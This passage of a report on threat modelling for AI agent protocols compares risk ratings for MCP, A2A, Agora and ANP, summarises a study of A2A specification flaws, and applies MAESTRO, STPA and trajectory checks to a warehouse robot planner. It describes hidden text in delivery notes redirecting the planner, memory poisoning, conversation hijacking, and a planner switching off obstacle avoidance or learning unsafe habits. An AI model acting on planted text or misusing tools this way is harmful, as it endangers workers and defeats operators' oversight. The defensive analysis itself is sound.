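A result of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. For example, a likelihood of 2 multiplied by an impact of 2 gives 4, a medium risk.

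No protocol was low-risk at every stage. MCP and Agora were the riskiest overall, with high risk in both operation and updates. A2A was mostly medium-risk. ANP did best in set-up, because its identities make it hard to impersonate another agent or copy its name, but its results in operation were mixed.

These 48 ratings are the researchers' judgements about the designs, not measurements of attacks, and they are only as current as the specifications they were based on. Anbiaee and colleagues describe A2A's cards as unsigned, but Ghumare dates the optional signature to July 2025. The accounts differ partly because A2A did not specify exactly how to produce and check a signature until version 1.0. Still, a reader who relied on the rating after March 2026 could miss an available protection.

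The comparison is better evidence about which weaknesses recur. In all four protocols, old credentials can persist after an update. MCP did not require servers to cancel them, A2A supported replacing them but did not require it, and Agora and ANP could leave old roles or application credentials in place. Weaknesses recur partly because the researchers chose ones general enough to apply to every protocol. But their reasons for each rating differ enough to show that four separate designs have much the same problem.

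### Looking for flaws in the specification itself

Lotfi and colleagues studied A2A 1.0 in more depth in September 2026. They treated the specification as a state machine, which lists every state an exchange can be in and every step from one state to another. For example, a task can move from "submitted" to "working" and then to "completed".

The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 short statements and kept the 283 that described states or steps. From these they built a map of 37 states and 76 steps. A language model then searched the map for places where an attacker could do harm without breaking a rule. They assumed that everyone followed every "must" and "should" and switched on every optional protection, so any attack that remained was due to something missing from the specification.

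Five searches produced 17 different candidates. An automated check rejected one, and the first three authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They accepted 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack.

| Stage | Flaws | General nature |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 | Unproven skill claims; weak rules on which signing keys to trust |
| Initiation | 1 | One client can enter another's conversation |
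| Execution | 4 | Updates that continue after access ends; results without integrity checks; clashes between simultaneous requests; unverified notification addresses |
| Interruption | 4 | Permissions that grow too broad; loss of the original requester's identity; agents that wait for each other in a circle; no time limit on a pause |

The circular wait can be an emergent failure, with no attacker involved.

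The evidence is stronger for three of the 11: the unproven skills, the shared conversation and the lost identity. For these, the researchers built separate mathematical models that included A2A's existing protections. A program found a way to violate the security goal in each model, but could no longer do so once the researchers added their proposed fix. They have not yet reproduced the flaws as attacks on running agents.

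They reported the two flaws they considered most severe, the shared conversation and the lost identity, to A2A's maintainers. The technical steering committee replied and is working with them on changes to the specification. This suggests that the committee takes the report seriously, but it doesn't show that the committee agrees all 11 are flaws.

The maintainers could reasonably dispute some of these gaps. Lotfi and colleagues count a protection as missing when the specification is vague about it and leaves it to each builder. A builder can close one such gap by checking who owns a conversation, and an attacker would also need to know the conversation's identifier. There is also disagreement over A2A's guidance on credentials. Ghumare explains that credentials should go straight to the agent that needs them, so that agents in between cannot read them. Lotfi and colleagues reply, in effect,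 that this can't be enforced if nobody can tell which agent in the chain asked for them.

The study's accuracy figures need care as well. Of the 15 distinct candidates that reached the reviewers, 11 were genuine, which gives a precision of 73.3%. The researchers also report an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of all real flaws that a method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × share found ÷ (precision + share found)

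Their score of 84.6% is correct only if their system found every flaw. They must have counted only the flaws it proposed, so the score doesn't measure how many it missed. It probably missed some, because on 14 other protocols with known maps, the same method recovered 96% of the states but only 71% of the steps, and it could easily overlook a flaw that depends on a missing step.

Even so, the method suits a protocol that changes often, because the maintainers could repeat it for every new version. One complete run cost about $41 in computing, and each accepted finding took roughly 15 minutes to check. Simply asking a strong language model to find flaws in the specification produced nine candidates, all wrong.

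### How many combinations are there?

The case against listing risks in advance often rests on numbers. Suppose a company has six agents, and each pair can use any of three protocols, each with four optional features that can be on or off:

pairs = 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15

settings for one pair = 3 × 2⁴ = 48

settings for the whole system = 48¹⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

A computer checking a million settings per second would need about 500 billion years to check them all. One more optional feature would multiply the number of settings by 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

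This argument is weaker than it seems, because many settings can share the same risk. If one of the three protocols has a flaw that no optional feature prevents, the flaw is present in every setting where at least one pair uses that protocol. That is 99.8% of the settings, but a list can describe the flaw in one sentence.

Testing does not require every setting either, because many flaws depend on only one or two choices, such as a particular protocol with a particular feature switched off. For a single pair, six well-chosen settings cover every combination of any two choices. Six is the minimum because each of the three protocols needs one test with a given feature on and one with it off.

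The lost identity that Lotfi and colleagues describe appears only when work passes through at least three agents, so testing agents in pairs would miss it. Six agents can form 120 three-agent chains, counting different orders separately. But the flaw comes from the specification rather than any particular agents, so testing one suitable chain is enough to reveal it.

The argument from numbers is strongest for flaws that depend on an unusual combination of versions. Suppose a company upgrades its MCP gateway to approve calls by their header but keeps an older server that ignores the header. An attacker could write a header that labels the request a search and put a deletion in the body. The July version requires servers to reject such a mismatch, but the older server predates that rule. Each component follows its own version of the protocol, so only testing the two together would expose the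 problem.

### What a list can name in advance

A list can include a class of mistake before anyone has found it in a particular product. The table gives five classes that recur in MCP and A2A, with the nearest OWASP entry for each.

| Class | Example in MCP | Example in A2A | Nearest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifier works like a key | A basket number | A conversation identifier | T16 |
| Software accepts another party's description of itself | A tool description | Skills on an Agent Card | ASI04 |
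| An agent misuses delegated authority | Credentials reused at another login server, before July 2026 | The original requester's identity disappears | ASI03 |
| Somebody alters or reuses something that was once valid | A returned record of unfinished work | A login token that lasts too long | ASI07 |
| Old rules survive an upgrade | Deprecated features | Version 0.3 beside version 1.0 | T17 |

T16 shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Its short description includes "context hijacking", a fair name for entering another client's conversation, and OWASP published it nine months before Lotfi and colleagues described that flaw in A2A. But OWASP recommends strong authentication, encryption, checks on the data that agents exchange, narrow delegation and logging, and most of these measures would not stop the attack, because the attacker in the A2A study is an authenticated client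 who sends correctly formed messages. Logs might help to detect it.

On the earlier 0-to-2 scale, T16 therefore scores 1 for this flaw. It would score 2 if it also included a recommendation to check that the caller owns every identifier it presents. That check would apply to both A2A's conversations and the basket numbers that MCP servers began to issue after July 2026, and OWASP could have recommended it without knowing about either.

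No list can establish whether a given server makes that check, because the answer depends on the version of the specification, the software package, the optional features and whatever the builder added. A useful record of a flaw has to give these details precisely. For example, Anbiaee and colleagues report testing MCP version 1.25.0, but MCP's specification uses dates as version numbers, so this is presumably the version number of a software package. A team checking whether the result applied to its own system would have to work out which version of the specification that package followed.

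Risks are hardest to list in advance for protocols like Agora, which let agents agree on new rules while they are working. Nobody can have reviewed those rules beforehand, so no catalogue will contain their flaws. A company can still require its agents to check identifiers and limit delegated authority under any rules they adopt. For sensitive data, it can also restrict the agents to protocol documents that its staff have already approved, though this gives up some of Agora's flexibility.

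## How can a team find the risks its list leaves out?

A team can learn about a class of mistake from a list, but it has to examine its own system to find where that mistake could occur and what else could go wrong. Three methods can help. In layered threat modelling, the team looks for what can fail in each part of the software. In hazard analysis, it starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause it. In trajectory assurance, it checks whole sequences of actions, because steps that are each permitted can together break a rule.

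### A warehouse with a language-model planner

Suppose a company has 20 robots that carry pallets through a warehouse where people also work. A language model, the planner, reads incoming jobs and gives each robot orders such as "enter aisle 4" or "lift". Most jobs come from a supplier's agent over A2A. Every month, the company fine-tunes the planner on logs of its own completed jobs. A supervisor approves unusual jobs, and each robot has a separate safety controller that stops it when a person comes too close.

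A team working through the agentic Top 10 would quickly find several risks here. For example, hidden text in a delivery note could redirect a pallet, or the planner could misuse a maintenance function. The team would be much less likely to ask where idle robots park.

### MAESTRO: what can fail at each layer?

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) first appeared in February 2025 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework MAESTRO*. The framework divides an agent system into seven layers, shown here with the warehouse's components and an example question for each.

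| Layer | In the warehouse | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The planner's language model | What has it learned from the logs? |
| 2. Data operations | Stock records, floor map, training logs | Who can change them? |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The planner's software and the robot functions it can call | Which functions does it not need? |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Servers and the wireless network | What happens if the connection drops? |
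| 5. Evaluation and observability | Alarms and the supervisor's approval screen | How many requests can one person review? |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins and permissions | Whose goods can the supplier's agent move? |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The supplier's agent and the people on the floor | What does the planner take on trust? |

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, part of a public playbook adapted from an OWASP guide, sets out ten phases:

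1. Describe the system's purpose, its data and the laws that apply.
2. Assign every component to a layer and trace how data moves between them.
3. Identify possible attackers.
4. Find the points where data passes between parts that trust each other to different degrees.
5. Follow valuable data and credentials from creation to deletion.
6. Look for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers.
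7. Choose controls for each threat.
8. Check that the controls exist in the code.
9. Record the remaining risk and name an owner for it.
10. Document the result and decide what will trigger an update.

The sixth phase includes seven patterns that cross layers. In one, reviewers get too many requests and trust the agent too much. A warehouse team that checked this pattern would probably notice the danger of a tired supervisor. The layers also help because a team that has to fill in every row can't easily forget its training logs.

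The method has two important weaknesses for this warehouse. First, the search for threats begins with OWASP's T1 to T15, so it partly inherits that list's point of view. The playbook adds its own catalogue and includes questions about hazards such as unpredictable output, but its short version still has teams record which "threat actor" would exploit each threat. If the planner learns a bad habit by itself, there is no threat actor to record. Second, none of the layers is for motors, brakes or loads. The team could put the robots in the fourth or seventh layer, but the standard questions there cover networks and outside systems, not falling pallets.

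*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) provides some evidence that MAESTRO works in practice. It applies the method to an agent that monitors a computer network and confirms two attacks on a prototype. Replayed traffic overloaded the agent, and tampering with its log file poisoned its memory. Both attacks slowed the system measurably. But OWASP already lists resource overload as T4 and memory poisoning as T1, so these results don't show that the method finds more risks than a list does.

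For the supplier connection, the team could begin with *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025). The team would need to update the analysis, which dates from the month Google introduced A2A, almost a year before version 1.0.

### STPA: which decisions could cause a loss?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from safety engineering, used in fields such as aviation. It treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which give orders and receive feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes it in four steps, which the warehouse team could apply as follows:

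1. Define the losses and hazards. One loss is an injured worker, and one hazard is a robot moving in an aisle with a person in it.
2. Draw the control structure. The supervisor directs the planner, the planner directs the robots, and sensors report back.
3. Find unsafe control actions, which are orders that could lead to a hazard.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain why a controller might give such an order.

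*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. Here, the constraint is that no robot may move in an aisle while a person is there.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an order can be unsafe. The table applies the checklist to the order "enter aisle 4".

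| Problem with the order | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody collects a pallet of chilled medicine, and it spoils |
| Incorrect | The planner names aisle 5, where someone is working |
| Mistimed | The robot enters before a worker has left |
| Out of sequence | The robot enters before the aisle's gate has closed |
| Prolonged | The robot is still moving when the gate reopens |
| Stopped early | The robot halts halfway and blocks a worker's way out |

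In the fourth step, the team looks for causes. Suppose the workers' badges report their positions every three seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in that time, so the planner could send a robot into an aisle that looked empty in the last report, even though the badges and the planner were both working as specified. The robot's safety controller should still stop the robot, but the team would then have to ask whether a sudden stop could tip the load.

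STPA therefore finds failures that involve neither an attacker nor a broken part, as well as dangers in ordinary orders. For example, a team that listed "people can't leave during a fire" as a loss would check the planner's orders and discover that "wait here" could leave a robot blocking an exit.

The method depends on the losses and control structure that the team writes down. If the team leaves out a collapsing rack, it won't look for the causes. Training is easy to leave out as well. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* includes it by treating changes that data scientists make to a model as control actions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) goes further with DeepSTPA, an extended method that covers the development of a learning system in detail. The paper reports that ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA was more complete but more complex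 and slower. In the warehouse, the company's choice of training logs would count as a control action. If the company trains the planner only on logs of the fastest jobs, the planner may learn to send robots through the packing area, where people are walking.

The best evidence for STPA comes from *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), which compared it with two older safety methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart looked for the safety requirements of software. STPA was more effective than both older methods but took the most time. The experiment was small, used students and came before language-model agents. It makes it plausible that STPA would find more risks than a Top 10 security list, but it did not test this.

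A constraint also needs something to enforce it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining STPA with information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. The warehouse could label every delivery note as untrusted and block any order based on one from changing a robot's speed. The block would work even if the planner treated the note as reliable.

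### Trajectory assurance: do permitted actions add up to a violation?

Suppose a rack can hold 2,000 kg and the planner's software rejects any pallet heavier than 500 kg. The planner stores five pallets of 450 kg on the same rack.

| Pallet | Its weight | Total on the rack | Check of each pallet | Check of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 450 kg | 450 kg | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 450 kg | 900 kg | Pass | Pass |
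| Third | 450 kg | 1,350 kg | Pass | Pass |
| Fourth | 450 kg | 1,800 kg | Pass | Pass |
| Fifth | 450 kg | 2,250 kg | Pass | Fail |

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) argue that failures like this are a central problem for agents. They give two examples that involve no attacker. In the first, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network gradually lowers the priority of the emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together they break a rule on how quickly service must recover. In the second, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each with a good reason, and violates a rule about total observation time.

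Their paper sets out a research problem, not a finished method. A simple version for the warehouse would have four steps:

1. Write down a rule about the state of the system, such as the rack's limit.
2. Keep a record of that state.
3. Before each action, calculate what the state would be afterwards.
4. Block the action, or ask a person, if the result would break the rule.

For the rack, the third step is

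new total = current total + weight of the next pallet

This is harder with several robots. If the rack already carries 1,700 kg and two robots each bring 200 kg at the same moment, each check gives 1,900 kg and passes, but the rack ends up with 2,100 kg. The system has to reserve capacity for the first pallet before it checks the second. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues point out that existing tools for enforcing rules mostly monitor one agent, so they are unsuitable for violations that arise between agents.

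This approach catches violations that a check of single actions misses. It is much less useful for discovering risks, because it needs a written rule. A system that tracked every rack would still let robots park in front of a fire exit if its rules didn't cover exits. Language models can turn written standards into formal rules, but Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues warn that the results may be incomplete or inconsistent. Their paper contains no experiment, so the case for trajectory assurance currently rests on reasoning from such examples.

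### Twelve ways to lose something in the warehouse

The table compares twelve possible losses with the Top 10. "Named" means an entry describes the problem and the usual controls for it would help. "Partly named" means a team could follow the entry and still be exposed. The last column gives the method most likely to help a team identify each loss.

| Scenario | Nearest entry | Coverage | Method |
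|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a delivery note sends pallets to a thief's van | ASI01 | Named | Top 10 |
| The planner uses a maintenance function to switch off obstacle avoidance | ASI02 | Named | Top 10 |
| The supplier's login lets its agent move other customers' goods | ASI03 | Named | Top 10 |
| A tampered mapping tool sends robots to the wrong place | ASI04 | Named | Top 10 |
| An outsider replays an old order, and the robots ship it twice | ASI07 | Named | Top 10 |
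| After 200 requests, a tired supervisor approves an unsafe lift | ASI09 | Partly named | MAESTRO |
| The planner obeys planted text, and training on the logs makes this a habit | ASI01 | Partly named | MAESTRO |
| Training on the fastest jobs teaches the planner to use the packing area | ASI10 | Partly named | STPA that includes training |
| A robot enters an aisle before a worker has left | None | Absent | STPA |
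| Idle robots block a fire exit | None | Absent | STPA |
| The planner and the supplier's agent wait for each other while medicine spoils | None | Absent | STPA |
| Five permitted pallets overload a rack | None | Absent | Trajectory assurance |

The Top 10 names five of the twelve risks, partly names three and omits four. That is 42% coverage if only named risks count and 67% if partly named ones count too. These figures are weak evidence of the Top 10's coverage in general, since the example is invented and a different twelve would give different results. A generous reader could also class the early entry, the blocked exit and the overloaded rack under ASI02, because in each case the planner uses a legitimate function in a harmful way. But the main remedy for tool misuse is to limit an agent's tools, and this planner has to be able to move robots, park them and store pallets.

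A team would probably find the last four scenarios only by using the system-based methods. These scenarios have no attacker and no faulty component, so none of the ten entries gives a team a reason to look for them. A team using the Top 10 would come close to identifying the three partly named risks but would miss the cause, which MAESTRO or STPA would add.

The Top 10 works better for the first five, which a team could find in an afternoon by reading the entries. A team using STPA would get as far as "the planner gives an incorrect order", but it would need some knowledge of attacks to think of hidden text or replayed messages. An extension called STPA-Sec covers security, but it can't replace that knowledge.

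### When should the team look again?

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* recommends updating the threat model after major system changes, new legal requirements, significant changes in the threats, and incidents or near misses. It also sets a minimum of one review per quarter. It doesn't list a new version of the model as a separate trigger, which is a serious omission for this warehouse because, with monthly fine-tuning, the company could use three different planners between quarterly reviews.

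A full review every month would be too much work, so the company should match the review to the event.

| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new base model | The planner's habits | Simulated jobs that test routes, parking and planted text |
| A new A2A version | Message formats and optional protections | Tests of the supplier connection and every alarm that reads its messages |
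| A new partner agent | Permissions and the meaning of the data | The trust and permission questions, and a trial with harmless jobs |
| A new floor layout | Exits, aisles and rack limits | The hazard analysis for movement and storage |
| An injury or near miss | The team's assumptions | The part of the analysis that should have predicted it |

A partner can also change its agent without changing the protocol. Suppose the supplier's agent has always given weights in pounds and switches to kilograms after an update. If the planner still assumes pounds, it will treat a 450 kg pallet as 204 kg. Five such pallets would appear to weigh about 1,020 kg, so they would pass even the check of the rack's total weight. The company should require the supplier to announce updates, and it should weigh some pallets itself.

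Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are especially useful because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a robot enters an occupied aisle once a week, and one in 50 of these events injures someone. The first injury would come after about a year on average, and by then workers could have filed almost 50 reports. The company can also count near misses automatically by recording every time a safety controller stops a robot. But near misses help only if a person or system notices them, and they wouldn't expose a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared.

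### A place for risks without a category

The team needs somewhere to record a blocked fire exit, even though no list has a number for it. *Threat Taxonomy*, another part of the MAESTRO playbook, recommends local identifiers such as "ORG-T1" for threats that fit no existing category. A useful local entry would be short:

- **Risk:** ORG-T1, idle robots block a fire exit.
- **Control:** No-parking zones that the planner can't change.
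- **Test:** Order every robot to wait, and check the exits.
- **Owner:** The floor manager.
- **Next review:** After any change to the layout or the planner, and at least every quarter.

The playbook also reserves two numbers, T26 and T27, for future threats, which keeps the numbering tidy but doesn't help a team find those threats. The playbook assigned T16 to T47 itself and states that they are not official OWASP identifiers. Since December 2025, OWASP has used T16 for protocol abuse and T17 for supply chain compromise, while the playbook uses both numbers for other threats. A team that writes only "T16" in a report could easily mislead its readers.

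The playbook's list of its own blind spots is more valuable. It describes twelve threats that neither OWASP's T1 to T15 nor the playbook's own catalogue covers adequately. In one, a malicious agent uses A2A messages to plant false information in another agent's memory. In another, an attacker floods the logs with harmless entries to hide the important ones. Few frameworks are this open about their gaps. But almost all twelve threats are attacks on software, and none concerns robots or habits learned in training, so the list has gaps similar to those in the lists it is meant to supplement.

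### Can a severity score fill the gaps?

Once a team has recorded its risks, it can use OWASP's AIVSS, which scores how severe an agent's vulnerabilities are, to decide which to deal with first. Version 0.8 starts with a score from CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and adjusts it for ten factors that can make a flaw more dangerous in an agent. It also takes existing protections into account.

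AIVSS has its own list of ten core risks. One of them, untraceable agents, has no entry of its own in OWASP's agentic Top 10. Another, agents that interact insecurely with critical systems, might prompt a warehouse team to think about its robots. OWASP puts goal hijacking first in the Top 10, but it puts goal and instruction manipulation last in AIVSS, which orders risks by the severity that experts assigned. Two groups within OWASP can therefore disagree considerably about priorities.

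Scores help a team compare known flaws, but they can't rank a risk that nobody has entered. If the warehouse team recorded only the five risks that the Top 10 names, AIVSS could rank those five. The blocked exit would have no score and would get no money. The sorted table would look complete, which might make the team less likely to keep searching.

Some risks are hard to score even after a team has added them to its list. CVSS rates a vulnerability in a component, but the overloaded rack has no vulnerable component. The team could give such risks a simple rating for likelihood and harm instead, and review them alongside the scored ones. OWASP describes "future unknowns" under some of its ten core risks. These may help a team think of new variants of those risks, but not of a risk outside the ten.

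### What do cyber agencies and AI companies recommend?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote guidance on AI agents with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They recommend both threat modelling with up-to-date lists from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS and system-based analysis with STPA and STPA-Sec. They consider analysing components separately insufficient because risks often emerge from interactions. For incidents, they recommend CAST, a method related to STPA that looks for causes across the whole system.

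The agencies also warn that two existing frameworks, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's LLM Top 10, may miss attacks unique to agents. The warning does not cover OWASP's agentic Top 10, which the agencies include only as further reading. They present system-based analysis as preparation for future risks, separately from their advice on threat modelling before deployment. A warehouse where robots already move among people should do this analysis now.

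Their broader, stricter advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to extend the agents' autonomy in stages. Moving heavy pallets near people is not low-risk, so the company could reasonably start at night with nobody on the floor, and allow people in only after it has tested the scenarios that could injure them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in 2026. The paper organises protections by layer but does not set out a method for finding risks. It does include a quick test for whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The warehouse planner has all three if it can see other customers' stock, read delivery notes and reply to the supplier. Removing any one would make data theft much harder but would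 not address the fire exit problem.

The Forum also doubts that human approval always works, because reviewers may click through requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. The Forum recommends setting limits outside the agent's reasoning that no prompt can override, and reassessing continuously as agents become more capable.

### How much analysis can a small team afford?

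The strongest objection to all of this is the time and effort it takes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real World Agentic AI Threat Models*, from February 2026, reports that most teams its writer had worked with read about MAESTRO and then went back to their old code scanners. The article promotes an automated tool, so its writer has a reason to describe the manual method as impractical. Still, a team with a deadline would probably skip a ten-phase process.

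The playbook's shorter version, *Quickstart*, takes 30 minutes and covers the system's purpose, its layers, its trust boundaries, the main threats and some quick controls. It produces a list of 10 to 15 threats, which the playbook describes as a starting point, not a complete threat model. A team with a simple chatbot may not need even that. According to the playbook's *Overview*, MAESTRO is probably excessive for a model with no tools, memory or autonomy.

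A team can shorten STPA by limiting it to the most dangerous orders. If the warehouse has 20 kinds of order, the six-part checklist produces 120 questions. At five minutes each, they would take ten hours, not counting the time to write loss scenarios. If the team checked only "enter an aisle", "lift" and "wait here", it would have 18 questions and need 90 minutes. It would still find the early entry and the blocked exit, but would miss the two agents waiting for each other.

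Language models can reduce the work further. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present a free tool that automates parts of the analysis, and they report high accuracy on real STPA models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* also found language models effective at working through the six-part checklist. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found new hazards. For example, a tampered system description could steer the analysis, or the tool could email a report that still contained errors. People who know the warehouse should therefore write the list of losses themselves and check the model's suggestions against conditions on the floor.

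A small team would do best to read the Top 10 first, then spend half an hour on the layers, and then apply the six-part checklist to any order that could injure someone or that nobody could undo. Trajectory checks can start with limits that are already written down, such as the maximum load posted beside each rack. The longer analyses are worth the effort mainly where a mistake could cause serious harm. A company whose agent only drafts emails for a person to send can reasonably stop much earlier than one whose agent moves half-tonne pallets past its staff.
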